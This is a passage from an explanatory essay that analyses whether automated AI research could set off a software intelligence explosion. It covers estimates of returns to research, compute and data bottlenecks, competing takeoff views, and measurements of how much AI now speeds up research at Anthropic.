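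The central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The highest, 1.89 for language models, is the only one clearly above 1, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that uses OpenAI's spending and staff numbers since late 2022. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight in research input and staff one-third, which yields an r of about 0.96. Their estimate of r for language models is therefore nearly 2 or slightly below 1, depending on whether they count papers or a company's resources.

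Both measures of effort are incomplete. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer's *residual connections*, which carry a signal past some of the network's layers, owe much to computer vision. Counting OpenAI's resources misses academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would make r higher.

Chan and colleagues argue that the historical record may instead overstate r for a software intelligence explosion, which assumes fixed compute. Companies were using much more compute every year while software improved, and some software improvements help little without that growth. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, estimated that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. If compute had stayed fixed, efficiency would have risen less. Research also needs compute for experiments,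 and when Ho and Whitfill roughly adjust for this, all their estimates of r are below 1.

Estimates from other researchers vary just as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several. Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess, where decades of ratings give better data than AI research has. Davidson and Houlden found 1.2 for computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is based mainly on the compute needed to *run* an AI at a given level of ability, while most others use the compute needed to train one. The compute needed to run an AI is the better measure for this purpose, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run, but his main source covers only a few models over a short period.

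These estimates make acceleration plausible, but they cannot establish whether the true value is above or below 1. The growth rates behind them are rough, and small errors in those rates are enough to move an estimate across that threshold.

### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast AI progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's estimates were right. They averaged the central values for the three fields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the compute needed for training. The growth rate is ten times as high after 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

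The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, but the pace of the acceleration depends on the difference between them, which is even less certain than r. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months.

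The estimate of λ is probably too high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ is in the equation because researchers duplicate each other's work, which should make progress less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the value is unrealistic and say the data are too poor to estimate the two exponents separately. They hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable.

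Halving both exponents also raises the efficiency gain needed to make progress ten times as fast, from about 370-fold with the values that Chan and colleagues used to more than 100,000-fold. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because of physical limits. If software can become only 10,000 times as efficient, the tenfold speed-up happens with their values but never with the halved exponents, even though r starts at the same value in both cases.

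In the first version, progress also becomes infinite at 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up, which makes its date for the speed-up hard to trust.

### Improvement comes in cycles

In the growth equation, every gain in efficiency immediately adds researchers, who immediately produce further gains. Real AI development goes in rounds, because people or AIs have to design, build, test and deploy a better system before it can help with the next one. In Ord's examples, a round takes seconds for rewriting the software tools around a model, months for improving the training process, and decades for developing a new way of making chips. He shows that these delays make a vertical asymptote much harder to reach.

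Suppose each round increases A by A². If A grew continuously under this rule, it would have a vertical asymptote, meaning it would go to infinity in a finite time. In separate rounds, an A that starts at 2 grows to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of rounds. If every round takes six months, only 20 rounds fit into a decade, so there can be no asymptote. The same is true for any fixed minimum round length, however short.

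An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough for the total to stay finite. If rounds take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time, they all fit into a year. If the *n*th round takes 6/*n* months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the time per round also shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit.

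Ord calls this requirement the *Zeno condition*, after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. He proves that there is an asymptote exactly when generation times meet the Zeno condition and A also grows without limit over the rounds. Adding 1 to A in each round is enough to meet the second requirement. Larger gains per round cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* months, there is no asymptote even when each round multiplies A by 2^A.

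In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster, which would also speed up their own thinking. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and the whole series would take four years. Extra copies of an AI would get more done in each round of research but would not necessarily make the round shorter.

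Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote as the normal result of a strong feedback loop. He finds it quite plausible that AI progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI shortens generation times. Once they could not get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until the AI approached some limit and progress leveled off.

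The first worked case reaches its asymptote at 38 months only if the twentieth doubling takes a week and the fiftieth takes less than an hour. If each round doubled efficiency but took at least a month, efficiency could grow at most about 4,000-fold a year. That limit would remove the asymptote, but anyone living through the growth would hardly notice the difference. Ord makes a similar point about a much milder case. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, a decade of progress would still take only a year.

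The length of a round matters even without an asymptote. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like Yudkowsky's *k* for neutrons. It compares how much an improvement helps with later research to how much harder that research has become. If the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one round to the next. But if an improvement can't help until the next system is ready, that delay limits how fast the effects can grow, however much research a company does. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effects take at least ten months to double.

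### More researchers or better ones

In the equation, making AI more efficient has the same effect as buying more computers, because both add researchers. Ord therefore says that such models describe an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence. As an example of what is missing, Tadepalli notes that the equation implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have much effect on the world.

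Leaving out intelligence could bias the results either way. Ord thinks the equation gives something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors cleverer whenever that helped more than making them cheaper. Ho and Whitfill agree that a cleverer researcher may be worth many ordinary ones, which would raise r. But they also note that intelligence has probably risen more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

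Whether AI's intelligence is growing exponentially depends partly on the scale used to measure it, and there is no agreed scale. Chess programs, for example, have improved in roughly a straight line on the usual rating scale. But that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

Tadepalli addresses part of the problem by separating efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model, a software intelligence explosion needs sufficient returns on both, because extra AI researchers help less and less if people still have to do some of the work. He estimates the returns on capability from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and gets 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), well above the 1.07 he found for efficiency.

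He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. More usefully, he found that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. But his model treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it more efficiently, so it does not describe an AI with ideas that no number of weaker AIs would have.

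### Where each view fits in the model

Christiano's view is the easiest to express in the model. Efficiency follows the smooth curve for some r above 1, and its growth looks modest for years before it becomes explosive. Suppose world output followed a curve of the same shape, with each doubling taking a fixed fraction of the time of the last. If that fraction were at least a quarter, a four-year doubling would end before the first one-year doubling began, which is Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. The fraction is 0.84 in the first worked case and 0.76 with the values that Chan and colleagues used, so this growth would easily meet the test, even though it ends in a vertical asymptote.

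The curve also gives some support to his claim that AI must pass through speeds that people can follow. If efficiency is doubling every six months when AI takes over the research, no values of λ and β can bring the asymptote closer than six months, because the first doubling alone takes that long. In the model, people could follow the takeoff across a fairly wide range of r around 1, the value that corresponds to the keyhole Yudkowsky thought such a takeoff would have to fly through. For example, the first 32-fold gain takes 22 months at r = 1.5 and 37 months at r = 0.8.

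A takeoff in days or weeks therefore needs something the smooth curve doesn't contain, most simply a large jump in A. Suppose one company finds an idea that suddenly makes its software 1,000 times as efficient, which is about ten doublings. If r is 1.5, those doublings would otherwise have taken 31 months, and the software then improves 5.6 times as fast as before. If r is 0.8, they would have taken 100 months, and the software then improves only about a third as fast as before. The company's lead is longer in the second case because rivals without the idea take longer to catch up. The sudden-jump view can therefore be right about a single large insight even if AI research never becomes self-sustaining.

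A major scientific advance could also change the parameters. Burtsev notes that it could open up new ideas to find, or make each improvement help more with the next. Suppose a new method reduces β from 0.75 to 0.3 while λ stays at 0.6, which raises r from 0.8 to 2. Progress that was slowing would then accelerate, but it would not jump. If efficiency is doubling every six months when the change happens, the asymptote is still 32 months away. According to Burtsev, an AI research system that has just crossed the threshold may at first be hard to distinguish from one that is only improving quickly.

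Without a jump in A, Yudkowsky's takeoff in hours or days requires the new AI to make research much faster from the start, which means a larger δ and very short generation times. Soares's systems on steeper curves fit this description, since each new method would begin with its own values of A, δ, λ and β. The disagreement over speed is therefore more about whether one discovery can replace a process that doubles every six months with one that doubles every few hours than about whether r is 1.2 or 2.

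Hanson's view involves more than one company. Suppose an improvement at each of two companies leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement at the same company and 0.4 times as much at the other. If they keep their work secret, each company's gains die out. If they learn from each other, each improvement leads to 1.1 times as much further improvement in total, and progress sustains itself across the industry. Burtsev proves a general version of this result. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore doesn't have to happen inside a single project, and secrecy could prevent it.

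Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) falls between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. Eth and Davidson use a smooth equation like Christiano's, but they ask what happens once AI has automated all of AI research. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4, and most of that range implies that progress would accelerate with no new hardware, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects. Even at the top value of 4, with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, progress would take a while to gather speed. If the first doubling takes six months, the asymptote is about 18 months away. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

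The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more detailed model that also falls in between. It adds *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, so a better AI can improve the quality of research as well as the amount. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments. If taste doubles *m* times when effective compute doubles, better taste alone can drive a self-sustaining acceleration when *m* > β. This is the condition λ > β with *m* in place of λ.

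Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, chose values that give this outcome a 38% chance. In his median simulation, superintelligence arrives five years after coding is fully automated, though he and co-author Daniel Kokotajlo expect a faster takeoff than their model predicts. The group acknowledges in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) that only some of the model's values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

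METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It leaves out fully automated coding and superhuman research taste. Its median prediction is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. If this is roughly right, existing trends in compute and automation are enough to cause enormous change within a decade, and the disputed assumptions about taste mainly affect how soon it happens.

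None of these smooth models can test Yudkowsky's argument about the system with nineteen of the twenty critical insights. In the growth equation, a 1% gain in A always adds 1% to the research workforce, so a slightly worse AI is always slightly less useful. Yudkowsky rejects that premise, so using the equation as evidence for gradual progress assumes part of the conclusion. The equation also cannot distinguish a 3% improvement every year for a hundred years from a single idea that makes AI 19 times as efficient, because both give the same average growth over the century. A modeler could add random jumps, or a second project whose A stays near zero until its last piece is in place, but would then have to choose the size and frequency of the jumps.

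## Could computing power, data or slow experiments limit the acceleration?

The growth equation assumes that enough AI researchers can speed up every part of research. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 days, and that AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster but cannot help with the other 20. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so research runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 days, so research cannot run more than five times as fast. The work AI cannot speed up is a *bottleneck*, an input or task that limits the whole process however fast the rest becomes.

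The maximum overall speedup rises quickly as the share of work that AI cannot speed up shrinks. It is 20 times if AI can speed up 95% of the work, and 100 times if it can speed up 99%. People can also work around bottlenecks. Researchers who no longer have to write code can help with the work that AI cannot do, and a company that cannot run more experiments can choose its experiments more carefully. Most of the disagreement about bottlenecks is about how far people can work around them.

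### Labour and compute

Many AI research experiments test a new method by training a model, which uses compute. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips does not, so each researcher has less compute for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson describes this as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

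Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. If K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, total research effort F is

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula raises each input to a power, takes a weighted average, and undoes the power. The weight on compute is γ (gamma). The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 0, research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, and extra labour achieves nothing without extra compute. If σ is below 1, more labour helps at first, but with compute fixed it cannot raise research effort past a ceiling. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling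 but grows more slowly than labour does.

The table shows how many times research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The 100-day project follows the same formula, with σ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 on the part that AI cannot speed up. An elasticity below 1 can still allow a large speed-up, especially if it is close to 1 or the company starts with plenty of compute. If the weight on compute were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the ceiling in the first row would rise from 2 to 10.

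In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put this formula into the growth equation and worked out when progress would become explosive with compute fixed. If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort, r, must be above 1, as in the simpler equation. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1/(1−γ), which is 3 if compute has two-thirds of the weight. The lower figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* come from a similar adjustment, which cuts the estimates of r to about a third, so even the highest, 1.89, falls to about 0.6.

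If σ is below 1, progress becomes explosive only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then make progress explosive without AI.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. For example, σ is 2 if they use 2% more compute per researcher whenever wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, which they pieced together from company accounts, job advertisements, rental prices for chips and estimates of the compute behind published models.

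With raw compute as the compute input, K, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, was 2.58, which means that each could easily replace the other. When K was instead the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from 0. By that estimate, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

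The answers differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If they needed calculations, they were switching to compute as it became cheaper, which suggests that it could replace labour. But if they needed large experiments, they were spending more on them despite the rising cost, which suggests that they could not do without them.

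Neither estimate is reliable. The figure of 2.58 falls to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio in a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments the same every year, so the data contain no example of what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

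*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took about 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. How large the ratio is would not matter if it had stayed constant, but outsiders do not know whether it did.

### Do useful experiments have to grow?

The likelihood of a compute bottleneck depends largely on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. The Transformer is a good reason to think they must, because small experiments would have underrated it. Whitfill and Wu's results also somewhat support this view. If only raw compute mattered, their estimate of σ should have stayed the same when they accounted for the size of the largest training runs, but it changed completely.

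On the other hand, researchers can already train a series of small models and extend the trend to predict how a much larger one will perform. If a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an explosion, but if AI kept getting better at extrapolation, the same chips would support more and more useful experiments. Better judgement about which experiments to run would also help. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

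The Transformer may also be a misleading example, because companies were buying more compute every year and had good reason to look for methods that used it. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Extra labour can probably replace a good deal of compute at first, by avoiding badly chosen experiments and catching mistakes before they waste a training run. It should help less once most of the remaining experiments are necessary. If this is right, research would speed up a lot before compute began to limit it, but nobody has measured how much.

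### Research that only people can do

Tadepalli's model covers a different bottleneck, the tasks that still need people. It separates AI's efficiency from its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do.

Efficiency gains alone eventually reach this limit. With Tadepalli's values, unlimited AI labour can raise research output only about 62-fold if people still have to do 20% of the tasks. This is much higher than the fivefold limit for the 100-day project, mainly because all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks. His value of σ for research tasks, 0.61, also lets plentiful work on some tasks make up slightly better for scarce work on others.

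Greater AI capability alone cannot speed up research indefinitely, because it adds no workers. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough AI to do the work of another 9,000 cannot get more done than 10,000 researchers could, however many tasks the AI learns.

To state the condition exactly, let A be the general level of AI technology. Suppose efficiency grows in proportion to A^η (eta), and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) (mu). With the number of people and chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

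λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1−σ) × β

where λ and β again stand for duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The AI workforce must grow fast enough to make up for harder ideas, and human-only tasks must disappear fast enough not to hold it back. If one kind of task can more easily substitute for another, automation does not have to be as fast.

Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. By his central estimates, AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, so efficiency is growing only slightly faster than staff. The margin is wider for automation. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, although he credits only 46% of the growth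 to better software. Efficiency was the only obstacle to a self-sustaining acceleration in 37% of the simulations, compared with 7% for capability.

Estimates of efficiency growth in his sources also vary widely, from about 3.2-fold a year to only 1.1-fold when counting only the improvements that help equally at every scale. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

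Tadepalli's finding that efficiency matters more depends on assuming that the time a task takes is the only thing that makes it hard to automate. AI may complete month-long programming projects well before it can make a quick but difficult decision about which line of research to abandon. In that case, capability would improve more slowly than he estimates. His model also leaves out compute for experiments, so AI could meet both of his conditions and still run into the limit Whitfill and Wu studied.

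### A threshold of 15% per point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines these effects into one condition. A self-sustaining acceleration requires

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

The paper estimates that r, the return to research, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The paper measures capability in points on Epoch AI's main index, where doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, a gain of 4.5 points must double research effort to produce the next doubling of efficiency, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

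The best available estimate is that research productivity rises by about 9% for each point that models gain. It comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points. The paper treats the fourfold figure as an overestimate, and reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. However, the gain per point has been growing, since recent models have added far more to research productivity than early language models did.

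This calculation is very sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every kind of improvement. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7% per point. A true figure of 9% would exceed that threshold, so it is too early to conclude that the loop is clearly below it.

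Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate for a while, but even eliminating that process's compute use would only halve the total. The paper calls this a "growth spurt". AI is likely to help most where it can check results cheaply, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. In one METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

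### More chips and better chips

If computing power limited research effort, progress would still continue, because companies keep buying chips. The total computing power of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Research effort would grow at the same rate, and software would keep improving quickly without accelerating.

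AI can also help design and make chips. Better chips allow more experiments, which lead to better software, and that software helps develop the next generation of chips. Companies can also spend revenue from AI on more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these loops together. It finds that growth becomes explosive if the combined loops outweigh diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone does not. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years.

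Growth could not be infinite in practice, because chip factories take years to build, which limits how short each generation can be. The simulation is more useful as an argument that a small amount of automation outside software could make a large difference. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances fast enough, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

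Hardware feedback makes eventual acceleration more likely, but it mostly supports the case for a gradual takeoff, because new factories and data centres are slow to build and local opposition can stop them. American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Steps that take time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding chips does not always shorten that time. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but finishing each experiment sooner requires better technology, such as faster chips.

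The time needed to train new models matters more as progress speeds up. In the worked case with r = 1.5, efficiency takes six months to double at first, but less than three months from the sixth doubling onwards. If every doubling required a new model that took at least three months to train, a thousandfold gain would take 37 months instead of 31. A millionfold gain would take 67 months instead of 36.5, nearly twice as long.

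Companies can also improve a model they have already trained, which is usually quicker than starting again. If their methods become twice as efficient, they can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson conclude that workarounds for fixed compute and training time could still allow a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues are less sure how much the workarounds for training time can help.

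Large numbers of researchers also have to divide up the work without repeating one another. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology", such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual growth models still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

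AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with everything the others know. But the copies may also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Data from outside the data centre

AI systems have learned mainly from text on the internet and from examples that experts produce. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to provide useful examples for an AI that outperforms them.

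Reasoning models partly avoid this problem in mathematics and programming, where computers can check their answers. Much of AI research is similar, because an AI can change a training method and measure whether the result improves. Biology often requires laboratory experiments, which take longer, cost more and give less certain results. AI might therefore become extremely good at improving AI long before it is as good at developing medicines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar possibility, in which progress accelerates in the abilities that help AI research but not in the broader abilities that raise economic output.

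Forethought, a research group, replies that software progress already means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. An AI that discovered how to learn from far fewer examples could probably use that method on real-world tasks too. This reply is convincing if past progress came mainly from better learning methods, but some researchers think it came mostly from better data. If they are right, the historical rate of software progress partly reflects a growing supply of good data, and forecasts based on that rate may be too high.

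### Limits that an insight could remove

Some of these limits would slow any takeoff. Better AI software does not make cells divide faster or let a company build a chip factory in a week, although good simulations might replace some physical tests. These physical limits would mostly slow the growth of hardware and AI's effects on the outside world. An AI running on existing chips could still become much more capable in the meantime.

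Other limits come from current methods. People learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that language models train on, so learning from much less data is possible. An AI method that needed that little data might also need shorter training runs and smaller experiments. Byrnes expects something like this from brain-like AI, and the sudden-jump view depends on such a method being possible and still undiscovered.

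A shortage of compute could even make a sudden jump larger. Steady progress from many small improvements requires continual experiments, so the leading companies would slow down if they ran short of compute. If a group then discovered a method that needed far fewer experiments, it would pull further ahead than if its rivals were still improving quickly.

Gradualists can reply that the group would still need experiments to tell the right method from promising ideas that do not work. If those experiments must be large, the companies with the most chips have the advantage. If small ones are enough, thousands of academic researchers could find the method too, and rivals could test it with few chips as soon as they heard about it.

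## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI helps them build the next model. The figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. A company may report how much of its code AI writes, how much time AI saves on a task, how much more a researcher gets done in total, or how much faster its models improve. Only the last measures how much AI speeds up AI progress, and it is usually much smaller than the others.

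Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and the other half planning experiments and interpreting results. AI now writes 90% of her code, and the coding takes a fifth as long as before. A week's work now takes her 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of a week, so she gets about 1.7 times as much done. But she has no more compute for experiments than before. If labour and compute matter equally and can partly replace each other (an elasticity of 1), research effort rises only by a factor of √1.7, or about 1.3. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, and AI has not sped those up. If training compute quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, the models now improve about 13% faster.

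| Measure | Value in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% |
| Speed-up on coding tasks | 5-fold |
| Researcher's total output | 1.7-fold |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.13-fold |

### Code and tasks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (approved and added to its codebase) as of May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times as high as in 2024.

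Such claims have been premature before. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. After that period had passed, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the prediction had not come true, even at Anthropic. The later figures suggest it was early by about a year. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic also concedes that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

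In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs. The main result was that Claude led about a quarter of the company's work in this area, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from high-level instructions while a person only supervises.

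A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured Claude's part in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

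A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but these percentages don't directly measure how much research has sped up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would run 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because supervising it takes time. One copy of Claude also graded what another had found, so both may have made the same mistakes.

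### Why self-reports mislead

In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR directly measured how AI affected the speed of open-source developers working on tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took about 20% longer on tasks where they could use AI, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR later ran a similar trial with newer tools, and the data suggested that developers were faster with AI. By then, however, many developers did not want to do some of their tasks without AI and withheld them from the trial, which probably made the measured benefit too small. The first trial is still relevant because it showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up at all.

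Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have the same weakness. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report as evidence that AI was not close to automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and answer options that were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests.

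The self-reported figures have grown. A LessWrong thread by wunan cites an Anthropic document in which heavy users of the company's AI reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The figure in a later survey was 4x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an average of about 12x by October 2026, though this came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji. If people exaggerate by roughly the same factor each time, the speed-up could have increased even though the reported figures are too high. But even the increase is uncertain, because different groups answered different questions in each survey.

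### From eight times the code to more than twice the output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate researchers' total output without asking them. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person and asked how much more research it implied, using a standard formula from economics:

output = (code)^α × (other work)^(1−α)

Here α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, so if researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

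This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. Kwa also tried other values, and the answer hardly changed. The table shows why. In each row, researchers divide their time as productively as they can and end up with eight times as much code.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
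| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

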